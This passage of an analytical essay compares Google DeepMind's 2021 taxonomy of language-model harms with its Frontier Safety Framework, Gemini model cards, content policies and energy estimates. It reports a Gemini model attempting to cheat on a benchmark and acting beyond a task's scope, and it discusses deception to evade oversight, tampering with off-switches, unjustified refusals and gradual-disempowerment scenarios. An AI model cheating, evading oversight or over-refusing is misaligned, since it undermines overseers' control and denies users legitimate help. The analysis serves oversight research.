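Google reported improvement on such measures for Gemini 4 Carbon later in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% during coding work with Google's teams, and that actions beyond a task's scope fell by 26%. It also reports that Carbon attempted to cheat 0.4% of the time on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, and never succeeded. These results are about tendencies, so they may help Google accept the risk of a model at the TCL, but they do not put Carbon further below it. A more capable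 model can be better behaved and also better able to evade oversight. Fewer alerts could in principle mean that less misbehaviour was detected, not that less occurred, although the low cheating rate points towards a real improvement.

### How much of this was new

The behaviours in *Alignment of Language Agents* ended up in different parts of Google's rules. The placements below are an interpretation.

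| Behaviour in 2021 | Main treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harmful content | Content policies and ordinary product tests |
| Gaming an objective | Alignment assessment for Argon, but no threshold |
| Deceptive language | The TCL, if the deception helps a model evade oversight |
| Manipulative language | The manipulation CCL, if a person misuses it to cause severe harm |
| Tampering with feedback or an off-switch | The TCL, if it could significantly undermine human control |

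Google DeepMind had considered misalignment before 2025. The 2021 paper described models that only appear to share their designer's objective, and by March 2024 the laboratory was testing whether Gemini could copy itself and reason about itself. The taxonomy refers to alignment research, so the ethicists knew of the problem when they excluded it.

Shared authorship is weaker evidence of influence on the Framework. It shows what people knew and whom they worked with, but a company rule can have many origins. The taxonomy cited the alignment paper because it left that subject to others, so the citation is not evidence that the taxonomy contributed to it. Google's later citation of the AGI safety paper for its safeguards against misalignment also suggests that the influence came from the safety researchers. The two lines of research are best described as parallel, with some people in common,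 and with the alignment line supplying this part of the Framework.

The meaning of misalignment narrowed between the 2021 account and the Framework. In 2021, a chatbot's insult could count as an alignment failure if its designer had not wanted it. The Framework's threshold covers only the ability to undermine control, so only part of the 2021 account became a release rule.

Automated AI research has a weaker link to the ethics work. Google DeepMind set thresholds for it in version 1.0 of the Framework, nine months before adding deceptive alignment, and no category from 2021 or 2023 led to them. The nearest category, on automation and work, concerned a different harm. If a model replaced a team of Google researchers, the concerns under the 2021 taxonomy would be their jobs and who received the savings, while the Framework treats the replacement as a warning that AI may be advancing faster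 than society can manage.

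## Bias, toxicity, false information and privacy

The Framework has a threshold for loss of human control, which Weidinger and colleagues left off their 2021 list of 21 risks. But of the ten risks in the list's first three areas (discrimination and toxicity, information hazards, and misinformation), the Framework partly covers only one, because leaked security flaws can help a cyberattack. Its CBRN domain also covers the dangerous biological information that the researchers added in 2023. Google deals with the rest through content policies, product tests and launch reviews.

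Unlike the Framework, these ordinary processes have a documented link to the taxonomy. Google assessed the likely benefits and harms to society of the first Gemini models, and a copy of the Gemini report on HackerNoon cites the 2021 taxonomy as one source for those assessments. They covered factuality, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks, and "representation and inclusivity". Cybersecurity and biological risks later became Framework domains, but at that stage they were still on the same list as social harms.

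### What the content policies prohibit

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce: material that sexually exploits children, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google kept its policies for Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi.

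The rules on hate speech and harassment cover much of what Weidinger and colleagues called toxic language. The medical rule covers part of their concern about material harm from bad information, but not bad legal advice. It also works better for general claims than for individual cases. Saying that antibiotics cure flu plainly contradicts medical consensus, but there is no consensus about a particular user with a sudden headache and double vision, even though it would be dangerous to tell them they are probably hungover.

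A stereotype that doesn't dehumanise anyone, such as a model always writing about nurses as women, doesn't break any of the six rules. The relevant commitment is a general one in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which says the company prioritises "neutral and inclusive design principles" to minimise unfair bias. An ordinary false statement doesn't break a rule either. Google DeepMind lists hallucinations among Gemini 3 Pro's known limitations, and Google tries to reduce them partly by grounding answers in search results.

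### Launch reviews and the bodies that approve releases

Google reviews its models separately from the products it builds on them. Model requirements cover training data filtering, performance, compliance with the policies, and criteria for safety, privacy and security. Product requirements also depend on who will use the product and what it produces. For example, a product that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to identify its output as AI-generated, and one for children may need parental supervision.

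Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results, mitigations and risks and decide whether to launch. Under the AI Principles, the likely benefits should substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Reaching a Critical Capability Level, by contrast, triggers set procedures however useful the model is. Google has published no comparable threshold for bias or inaccuracy.

It has also become harder to tell who makes the final decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said the council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. Two months later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) stated that a different body, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases. Google does not explain how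 the two divide the work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who review the ethics assessments can still block a release. A third body, the AGI Futures Council, is made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members and advises on long-term questions.

The May 2025 card also describes "assurance evaluations", which evaluators outside the model team ran. They kept the prompts secret from the team so that it could not train the model to pass the tests, a safeguard Weidinger and colleagues had recommended in 2023. The Gemini 3 Pro card describes testing by specialists outside the model team but does not mention secret prompts.

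### What the model cards measure

The model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash report the same five automated measures, each as a percentage-point change from an earlier model.

| Measure | Better if | Gemini 3 Pro compared with 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in text | Lower | −10.4 | −0.4 |
| Policy violations across several languages | Lower | +0.2 | +5.4 |
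| Policy violations in replies to images | Lower | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Tone on sensitive topics | Higher | +7.9 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +3.7 | +1.1 |

These changes are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An increase of 5.4 points could mean that violations rose from 1% to 6.4% of replies, or from 20% to 25.4%. Google DeepMind describes the change in Gemini 3.8 Flash as a slight regression in languages other than English. Its staff checked the flagged replies by hand and found that the vast majority were false alarms or not egregious.

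Google DeepMind sets "required launch thresholds" for child safety but has published none for safety in languages other than English. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2022 that a measurement is of little use without a threshold, and the lack of published thresholds for other languages is a good example of this problem.

The measure of unjustified refusals addresses a side effect that the 2021 taxonomy described, in which filters against toxic language make a model less useful to some social groups. A model that refuses to discuss the history of gay rights would score worse on this measure. But the published figure is an average over all borderline prompts, so it can't show whether the refusals mostly affect one group. In May 2025, Google DeepMind named excessive refusals and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

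An average can also improve while one area gets much worse. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro violated the text policies less often than its predecessor. FAR.AI found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the same model complied with almost all requests to argue for a position, even when the subject was mass murder or torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro made such arguments in 35% of cases on the same harmful topics. Both results can be correct, because Google's prompts cover six policies and FAR.AI tested one kind of request.

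### Results for Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the Argon card with the date 13 October 2026. The card has 14 pages, and the separate safety and security report has 217. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only six pages, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called that card's information on safety testing "meager". Much of the extra length concerns severe risks, since at least 80 pages of the Argon report cover frontier safety.

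According to thezvi's summary, Argon produced less prohibited content than Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave better answers on physical and mental health, and hallucinated less than a third as often. He complains that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that several other results rely on the same kind of selective comparisons he found for sycophancy. His criticism casts more doubt on the size of the improvements than on their direction.

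Outside evidence supports the result on hallucination. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate from only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so the share of all Argon's answers that are false is lower than 15%. For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, invents an answer to six, and admits that it does not know the other 34, its hallucination rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%, but only 6% of its replies are false.

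The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon has replaced Argon as Google's newest model and passed 99.2% of Google's internal tests of honesty in agents. Honesty differs from accuracy, because an honest agent can report something false that it has no reason to doubt.

### Which of the ten risks have a published measure

The next table compares the ten risks with Google's rules, the model card results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.8 Flash, and the Argon results above. The matching is an interpretation.

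| Risk in 2021 | Google's main rule or goal | Published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | General goal of minimising unfair bias | None |
| Exclusionary norms | General goal of inclusive design | None |
| Toxic language | Policies on hate speech and harassment | Only as part of a combined safety score |
| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Requirements for model performance | Average score across languages; none by social group |
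| Leaking private information | Privacy criteria at launch | None |
| Correctly inferring private information | Privacy criteria at launch | None |
| Leaking or correctly inferring other sensitive information | Policy on dangerous content; Framework for severe cyberattacks | Combined safety score; cyber tests |
| Spreading false or misleading information | No content policy on accuracy in general | Factuality and hallucination tests |
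| Material harm from bad information | Policy on medical advice | Combined safety score; health answers for Argon |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal acts | Policy on dangerous content | Combined safety score |

These sources give no measure for four of the ten risks. Two more, toxic language and leading users to unethical or illegal acts, count only towards a combined safety score. For lower performance, the sources give a measure for languages but not for social groups. Google may have run tests that these sources do not report, since it also publishes longer technical reports and applies privacy criteria that it does not describe in detail. But without the missing figures, readers of the cards cannot tell whether the latest Gemini model is more or less biased than the one before it.

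Google researchers had designed model cards partly to answer that question. In a 2019 proposal that Google reproduces in its 2025 report, they recommended that developers choose relevant factors, such as demographic groups, and report results for each factor and for combinations of them. Combinations matter because a face recognition system, for example, can work well for women on average and for dark-skinned people on average but badly for dark-skinned women. Google says it adapted the cards as generative AI advanced. The original format is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no single error rate to divide by group, but paired tests like the one for hiring tools would still be possible.

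Exclusionary norms are the hardest of the ten to measure, because they appear in a model's unstated assumptions. For Argon, Google monitors how well users can steer the model towards different viewpoints and values. A user could then ask for a definition of "family" that includes single parents, but Weidinger and colleagues were worried about the definition the model gives by default.

### The ethics researchers' own methods

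Some of the missing measures could come from work by Google DeepMind's ethics researchers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its rules. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025, and describes them as unstructured. Unstructured testing is good for finding unexpected problems but less good at showing which groups or topics nobody tested, because testers may keep returning to the attacks they know.

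*STAR* (2024), a study led by Laura Weidinger, proposed a more systematic way to test models. The researchers generated each tester's instructions from a set of parameters, such as the rule to attack and the demographic group to target. One tester might be told to make the model stereotype Black women, and another to make it stereotype white men. Because every conversation is labeled with its parameters, researchers can see which combinations they have covered and compare how often the model fails for each group.

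The study also had members of the targeted group assess attacks on that group, and they were more sensitive to the harm than other people. When judges disagreed, another person considered their reasons before deciding. Many annotation projects average such disagreements instead, which can erase the view of a minority that recognises an insult most others miss.

STAR could therefore provide the figures by social group that the model cards lack. It would not replace tests of ordinary use, because a high failure rate shows that a determined tester can provoke stereotypes about a group, but not how often they appear when a user asks for a bedtime story. Google listed STAR among the selected research in its 2025 report, but the Gemini model cards contain no results attributed to it.

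A second paper, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (April 2024), also led by Weidinger, summarised what Google DeepMind had learned from testing its own models. It argued that similar methods and institutions work for established harms, such as bias, and for emerging ones, such as dangerous capabilities, and that the people who study each kind of harm should develop tests together.

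The Framework appeared a month later with a separate procedure for severe risks. In principle, this is compatible with sharing methods across all harms, since a company can still apply stricter release rules to some. Google uses red teaming and outside testers for both severe risks and other harms. The separation is much clearer in its published results, where Google reports whether Gemini 3 Pro reached each critical level but has no comparable entry for discrimination.

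Research on the older concerns continued. Google's list of selected work from June 2024 to January 2025 includes a study of how different groups disagree about whether AI output is safe, and a set of tools for finding bias in health answers. It also includes a paper on assistants and "contextual integrity", the idea that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The idea suits the privacy risks described in 2021, because a correct guess about someone's health can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another.

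The clearest later addition is the FACTS Leaderboard, which addresses false information. Google published it in November 2025 to test how accurately language models answer questions about images and long documents, questions that require a search, and questions they must answer without outside tools. Google's 2026 report lists the leaderboard as an example of its recent research, along with work on cybersecurity, mental health and children. None of these examples is about bias. Measurement has advanced most for accuracy, which customers notice and competitors promote in their advertising.

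### The argument for setting mistakes aside

Of the ten risks, the three on misinformation and the one on lower performance are mistakes in the sense of the AGI safety paper, because the model lacks knowledge or ability. Shah and colleagues gave a specific reason for leaving mistakes out of their plan:

1. Nobody is trying to bring about the harm, so developers do not face an opponent who looks for gaps in their safeguards.
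2. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and independent checks, has made severe harm from human mistakes rare, and it should work similarly for AI.
3. Severe harm from AI mistakes is therefore less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and developers can reduce it further with known methods.

The first premise holds for most of these cases. A gap in a model's medical knowledge does not adapt to avoid detection, unlike a scammer, who will rephrase a request that Gemini refuses. Once developers have repaired the gap, it usually stays repaired.

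The second premise depends on people continuing to check. Hospitals and airlines have a second person check important decisions because two people are unlikely to make the same error. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that people rely more on a system that is usually right. If the second person begins to trust the AI system, the two checks are no longer independent.

Argon's improvement shows how large this effect would have to be to cancel out the progress. Suppose an older model gives 30 false answers in every 1,000 and its users notice 80% of them, so six go unnoticed. A new model that hallucinates a third as often gives ten false answers. If users still notice 80%, two go unnoticed. If they notice only 40%, six do, as before. Users would therefore have to become half as good at noticing errors, which is possible but far from certain. They may also ask a better model more serious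 questions, and then the same number of unnoticed errors would do more damage.

AI mistakes can also spread more widely than human ones. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients, but a model that makes the same error can repeat it to everyone who asks. However, a developer can correct the model once for all its users, while a medical school cannot retrain every doctor at once.

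Testing before release can also miss rare errors that become frequent when a product has many users. In November 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search engine, had 2 billion monthly users, according to InfoCom's *Νέο AI μοντέλο Gemini 3 από την Google* (2025). If each user read one summary a month, and one summary in 100,000 contained a particular kind of harmful error, testers who checked 10,000 summaries before release would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an example. After release, the error would occur about 20,000 times a month.

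Shah and colleagues were writing about severe harm and deliberately excluded harms that happen regularly, so this does not refute their conclusion. But while their argument can justify leaving mistakes out of a plan for preventing catastrophes, it can't show that existing methods keep the total harm from mistakes low.

The best reply is that a company can learn from frequent harms. If Google first releases the summaries to a million people, the error in this example should appear about ten times, and the company can fix it before other users see it. Shah and colleagues call this approach "observe and mitigate". It is sensible for a wrong opening time but would be reckless for biological weapons. Google's phased launches, user feedback and monitoring after release support this approach.

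How well the reply works depends on whether anyone notices the harm. Users report insults, and they discover that an opening time was false when they arrive and find the place closed. But a person who believes a false medical answer may never connect it with a later illness. A woman whom a hiring tool ranks too low does not see the other applicants' scores, and a Javanese speaker may not know that the same question gets a better answer in English. Finding such harms requires comparing groups, and the model cards give no results from such comparisons.

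## Jobs, inequality, the environment and other effects on society

Weidinger and colleagues put harms to jobs, equality and the environment in the sixth and last area of their 2021 taxonomy. A test that compared languages could show that Gemini answers worse in Javanese, but no test of a model could show what happens to wages when thousands of employers start using it. The taxonomy illustrates risks in the other areas with short invented exchanges between a user and a chatbot, but has none for this area because a question and an answer could not express these risks well.

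### Four risks and the idea of structural risk

Weidinger and colleagues focused their discussion of environmental harm on the energy and cooling water needed to run models. They expected running models to use more energy in total than training them, because Amazon and Nvidia had both estimated that running models made up at least 80% of their machine learning workload. The size of the harm would depend on how companies built models into products, how often people used them, and how much energy each prompt took. Many of these factors were unknown in 2021.

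"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" describes widespread unemployment as relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. It focuses more on the kind of work that would replace lost jobs: a few well-paid positions in research and many low-paid ones checking a model's output. Robots had made some warehouse work safer, but had also sped it up and left some workers with less freedom and less human contact. Customer service work could change in similar ways.

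A possible gap in copyright law put creative work at risk. A model might write a song different enough from the original to be legal, yet similar enough to replace it. The songwriter would lose income, while the public might gain cheaper music, so Weidinger and colleagues wanted more study of who would win and lose. The access risk was that some people might be unable to use the technology at all. A system that reads aloud and takes dictation could help people who cannot read, but only if they have a device, an internet connection and some skill in using them.

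All four fit the AGI safety paper's idea of structural risk reasonably well, but the match is looser than it looks.

| Risk in 2021 | What one developer could change | Among the 2025 examples of structural risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | The size and efficiency of its models, and its electricity supply | No |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Its own products, but not wages across the economy | Partly: inequality as a strain on democracy, and a lost sense of achievement |
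| Undermining creative economies | Its training data, and how closely its models imitate living artists | No |
| Unequal access | Its prices and the languages its models handle well | No |

Shah and colleagues define structural risk by the absence of a single party at fault, whereas the 2021 area groups harms by the kind of damage. A company that wastes electricity by training a needlessly large model causes environmental harm, but the harm isn't structural because the company could have prevented it by deciding differently. If a hundred companies build data centres in the same region and strain its power supply, the harm is structural, since no one of them could have prevented it.

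Conversely, two of the structural risks that Shah and colleagues list do not fit the early category, which covers jobs, art, energy and access. One is AI that makes it easier to attack another country and deny it. The other is a society whose values stop changing because everyone consults the same assistant on moral questions.

### The reasons for leaving structural risks out

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because each often needs its own approach and many require new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. They add that people may have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. They also expect these harms to develop slowly enough to allow time for a response.

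Structural harms are varied, but a better reason for treating them separately is that refusals and account checks can't screen them out, since nearly every request that contributes to them is legitimate. A water shortage caused by a data centre has little in common with the halving of a translator's fees. Misuse is varied too, since someone who wants a pathogen poses a different danger from someone who wants malware, but Shah and colleagues can plan for both because both have to get past the same safeguards.

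A developer can plan for a risk even if addressing it also requires institutions. Shah and colleagues say that safeguards against misuse work only if all frontier developers adopt them, because an attacker can otherwise switch to a less secure system, but they still plan against misuse. The important difference among the four risks is how much a developer can achieve by doing its own part, which varies a great deal. Weidinger and colleagues traced environmental harm largely to designers' decisions about training data, model size and training method. A developer also chooses which languages to support. It has far less influence over wages, which depend on labour markets, bargaining rights and employers' willingness to retrain people.

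The political argument is the strongest, because few people would want Google to decide how a country shares the income from automation. But a company can leave such decisions to others and still publish the figures they would need, such as how much electricity its models use or which tasks its customers automate.

The remaining argument is that slow harm is easier to counteract because there is more time to respond. This assumes that somebody notices the harm and that the people who notice still have the power to act. There are two well-developed criticisms of these assumptions.

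### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she challenged the habit of contrasting social risks with existential ones, meaning risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. She named the taxonomy as one example of this contrast.

Existential catastrophe is usually pictured as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh proposes a second, "accumulative" route, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These spread through the connections between markets, governments and infrastructure, and amplify one another. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse.

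She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance and fake media have destroyed much of the public's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot coordinate because so few people believe what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

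This matters for a company's risk assessments. Suppose a society has a 1% chance of breaking down after a major blackout, and ten AI products each add one percentage point. Assessing the products separately would show ten small changes, but together they raise the chance to 11%. Google derives its thresholds from the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and Shah and colleagues define severe harm in terms of incidents. Neither method is designed to add up small changes across products.

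Kasirzadeh argues that separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which harm can build up unnoticed, which she calls "the risk fragmentation problem". DeepMind's papers are a fair example, since the taxonomy excluded distant risks and the AGI safety paper excluded less severe ones. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, combined with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

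Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she puts no probability on it. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from most of the disruption, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

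The scenario also partly supports Google's priorities, because its trigger is a severe cyberattack, which the Framework addresses. Stopping that attack would matter a great deal, but a society in such poor condition would remain vulnerable to the next shock, even one unrelated to AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question whether people would still be able to act. Their paper appeared three months before the AGI safety paper, which cites it in a list of structural risks.

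They start by observing that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, and give two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to attract workers and please customers, who are largely the same people.

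AI could remove that dependence without any system disobeying. Suppose a firm lets AI agents choose its suppliers and handle its accounts because they are faster and cheaper than its staff. A rival that insists on human approval for each decision loses business and eventually does the same. As this spreads, less income goes to workers, who have less to spend, and a strike no longer stops production. The government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of employees. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

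They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps through a basic income, but have little say in how the economy develops. Strong growth figures would make the change harder to notice. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to correct another, for instance by having the state redistribute the profits, only shifts the burden. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill just when the state depends less on them.

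If this is right, the argument from time fails in an important case, because people become less able to respond as the need grows. There would also be a limit to what alignment can achieve, since people as a whole lose influence in the example even though each agent does what its owner wants.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. They also discuss taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up some of the economic benefits may fall behind others.

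### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and demanding new policies. He draws on the history of military technology to argue that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible.

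Jedlička's correction is useful but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, even if the result is more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies grown rich from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička can fairly reply that companies do not always win such contests.

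Resistance to AI would not necessarily make the transition safe either. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity". For example, a government might ban AI from whole professions after mass protests while a neighbouring country speeds up. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely and conflict is more likely, but conflict would be no easier to handle with a developer's safety plan.

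### What one developer can do

Shah and colleagues say that their work is relevant to these problems because better alignment techniques would help governments regulate AI according to "fuzzy specifications", meaning requirements that nobody can write as an exact formula. Suppose a legislature requires tutoring software to encourage independent thinking. No simple rule captures that, so the law would have little effect unless developers could train a model to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only that aligning individual systems is insufficient.

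Competition limits what a developer can do alone. If Google refused to sell agents that replace call centre staff, employers could buy them elsewhere, and the jobs would probably disappear anyway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports this point for gradual loss of control. It places much of the work of managing that risk downstream of the developer, in how society integrates AI and makes sure that people's basic needs are met.

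The reply is a convincing reason to leave employment policy out of a technical plan. It is weaker for energy use or language coverage, where a company can reduce part of the harm itself whatever its rivals do. It also doesn't explain why a company with billions of users should leave others to measure social effects.

### Structural risk in version 3.1

Google has since added structural risks to one part of the Framework. Version 3.1 lists them, along with misuse and misalignment, as ways AI that automates AI research could lead to severe harm. Google is concerned that such models may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It does not define structural risk there or in the glossary.

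The connection is mostly a matter of speed. Suppose a parliament needs four years to pass a law on AI, and a new generation of models appears every two years. The law arrives two generations late. If automated research shortens the interval to six months, a law that takes just as long to pass arrives eight generations late.

This also suggests why the Framework covers one structural risk, the speed of AI research, but not jobs or the environment. That speed depends on what models can do, and Google can observe it inside the company, so it fits a system of capability thresholds, unlike the distribution of wages.

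The safeguards fit less well, because measures such as monitoring and alignment training restrain a model or its users but don't give parliaments more time. The Framework requires approval for high-risk internal uses, so the company could slow its own contribution by refusing to let a model automate research. But it judges each use by how much it would increase the likelihood of harm, and the overall pace depends on every laboratory. Google also says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This is the closest the Framework comes to helping institutions respond, though the notice would arrive late.

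### Research on the economy and on groups of agents

Google DeepMind's researchers continued to study these subjects outside the Framework. The chapter on the economy in the 2024 report on AI assistants covers employment, job quality, productivity and inequality, with educational and programming assistants as case studies. This continues the 2021 concern with the quality of work as well as the number of jobs.

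In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Iason Gabriel (who led the report on assistants) and colleagues address the problem of many agents acting at once. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its "permeability" is how much events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. A sealed sandbox would be safe but worthless, so some connection always remains.

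Suppose thousands of AI purchasing agents notice a small rise in the price of rice and all buy at once. The price jumps, other agents react, and real shops run short before anyone notices. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, humans often won't be able to oversee them in real time, so Tomašev and colleagues want guardrails in place beforehand. For instance, a limit on how much agents can buy in an hour would make this market less permeable.

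They also worry that such markets could increase inequality, since a rich user's agent may outbid a poor user's. They explore giving agents equal budgets of a virtual currency for some purposes, so that the outcome depends more on how much each user wants something and less on what they can pay. An institution would need to run this system.

In December 2025, Tomašev and several of the same colleagues applied the idea to safety in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argued that general intelligence might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. Sébastien Krier, who had worked on the AGI safety paper, was a co-author. The research brings structural risk much closer to technical safety, because engineers can design a market for agents, but it does much less to help people such as a translator who has lost most of her clients.

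### The energy used by a Gemini prompt

Google's most concrete contribution is on the environment. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, published in August 2025 by Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google, estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

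They measured equipment in Google's own data centres. Besides the AI chips working on a prompt, they counted the ordinary processors and memory that support those chips, machines kept idle to handle sudden demand, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half their figure. They also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

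This gives the energy needed for each prompt, one of the quantities that Weidinger and colleagues lacked in 2021. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so the total can't be calculated from this figure. If the average equalled the median, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, and ten billion would use about 880.

Even the average energy use per prompt is uncertain, because a median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If five prompts use 0.1, 0.2, 0.24, 0.3 and 5 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 but the average is almost 1.2. The estimate also leaves out training and the generation of images and video.

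Critics objected to the water and carbon figures too. Shaolei Ren, who studies the environmental effects of computing at the University of California, Riverside, pointed out that Google counted the water used at its data centres but not at the power stations that supply them. Google's carbon figure also includes credit for the clean energy it buys. A figure based on the local electricity supply would show more directly what the power stations serving a data centre emit.

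Lower energy use per prompt is an improvement, but it may not reduce total use. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that cheaper training might lead developers to train larger models, an effect economists call Jevons' paradox. If each prompt takes a thirty-third of the energy but people send 40 times as many, total use rises by about a fifth. Outsiders can't tell whether the harm identified in 2021 is growing or shrinking unless Google publishes the total energy use of its AI services.

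### The Hassabis proposal of July 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out his own division of responsibilities in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He proposed a US standards body for the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American brokers under federal oversight.

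Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The tests would cover subjects close to the Framework's own, including cybersecurity, biological threats, other high-risk areas and signs of deception in AI agents.

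Hassabis asks what new economic models would let everyone thrive, and what would give people meaning and purpose. He says these questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone" and calls on every part of society to help answer them. He proposes an institution for the technical risks, but no body, budget or timetable for these social questions. Similarly, Shah and colleagues planned for misuse and misalignment and left structural risks to future work.

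Most of the criticism concerned the standards body. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it was unclear why companies in China and elsewhere would submit to American approval, and China had called for a global organisation open to all countries. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that there was no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. That is a little harsh, because the body could coordinate a slowdown among laboratories if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), although Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger one.

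His treatment of the economy seems thin compared with "We Must Act Now", a statement from the same summer. According to the newsletter Turing Post, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders signed it, including people from Google. They warned that AI could displace workers on a large scale and leave society far less time to adapt than it had during the Industrial Revolution.

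Hassabis is right that a technology company should not settle these matters. But he presents them as questions that will remain even if the technical problems are solved, and waiting until then to address them could be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose bargaining power as automation advances, so workers may by then have much less influence over what happens next.
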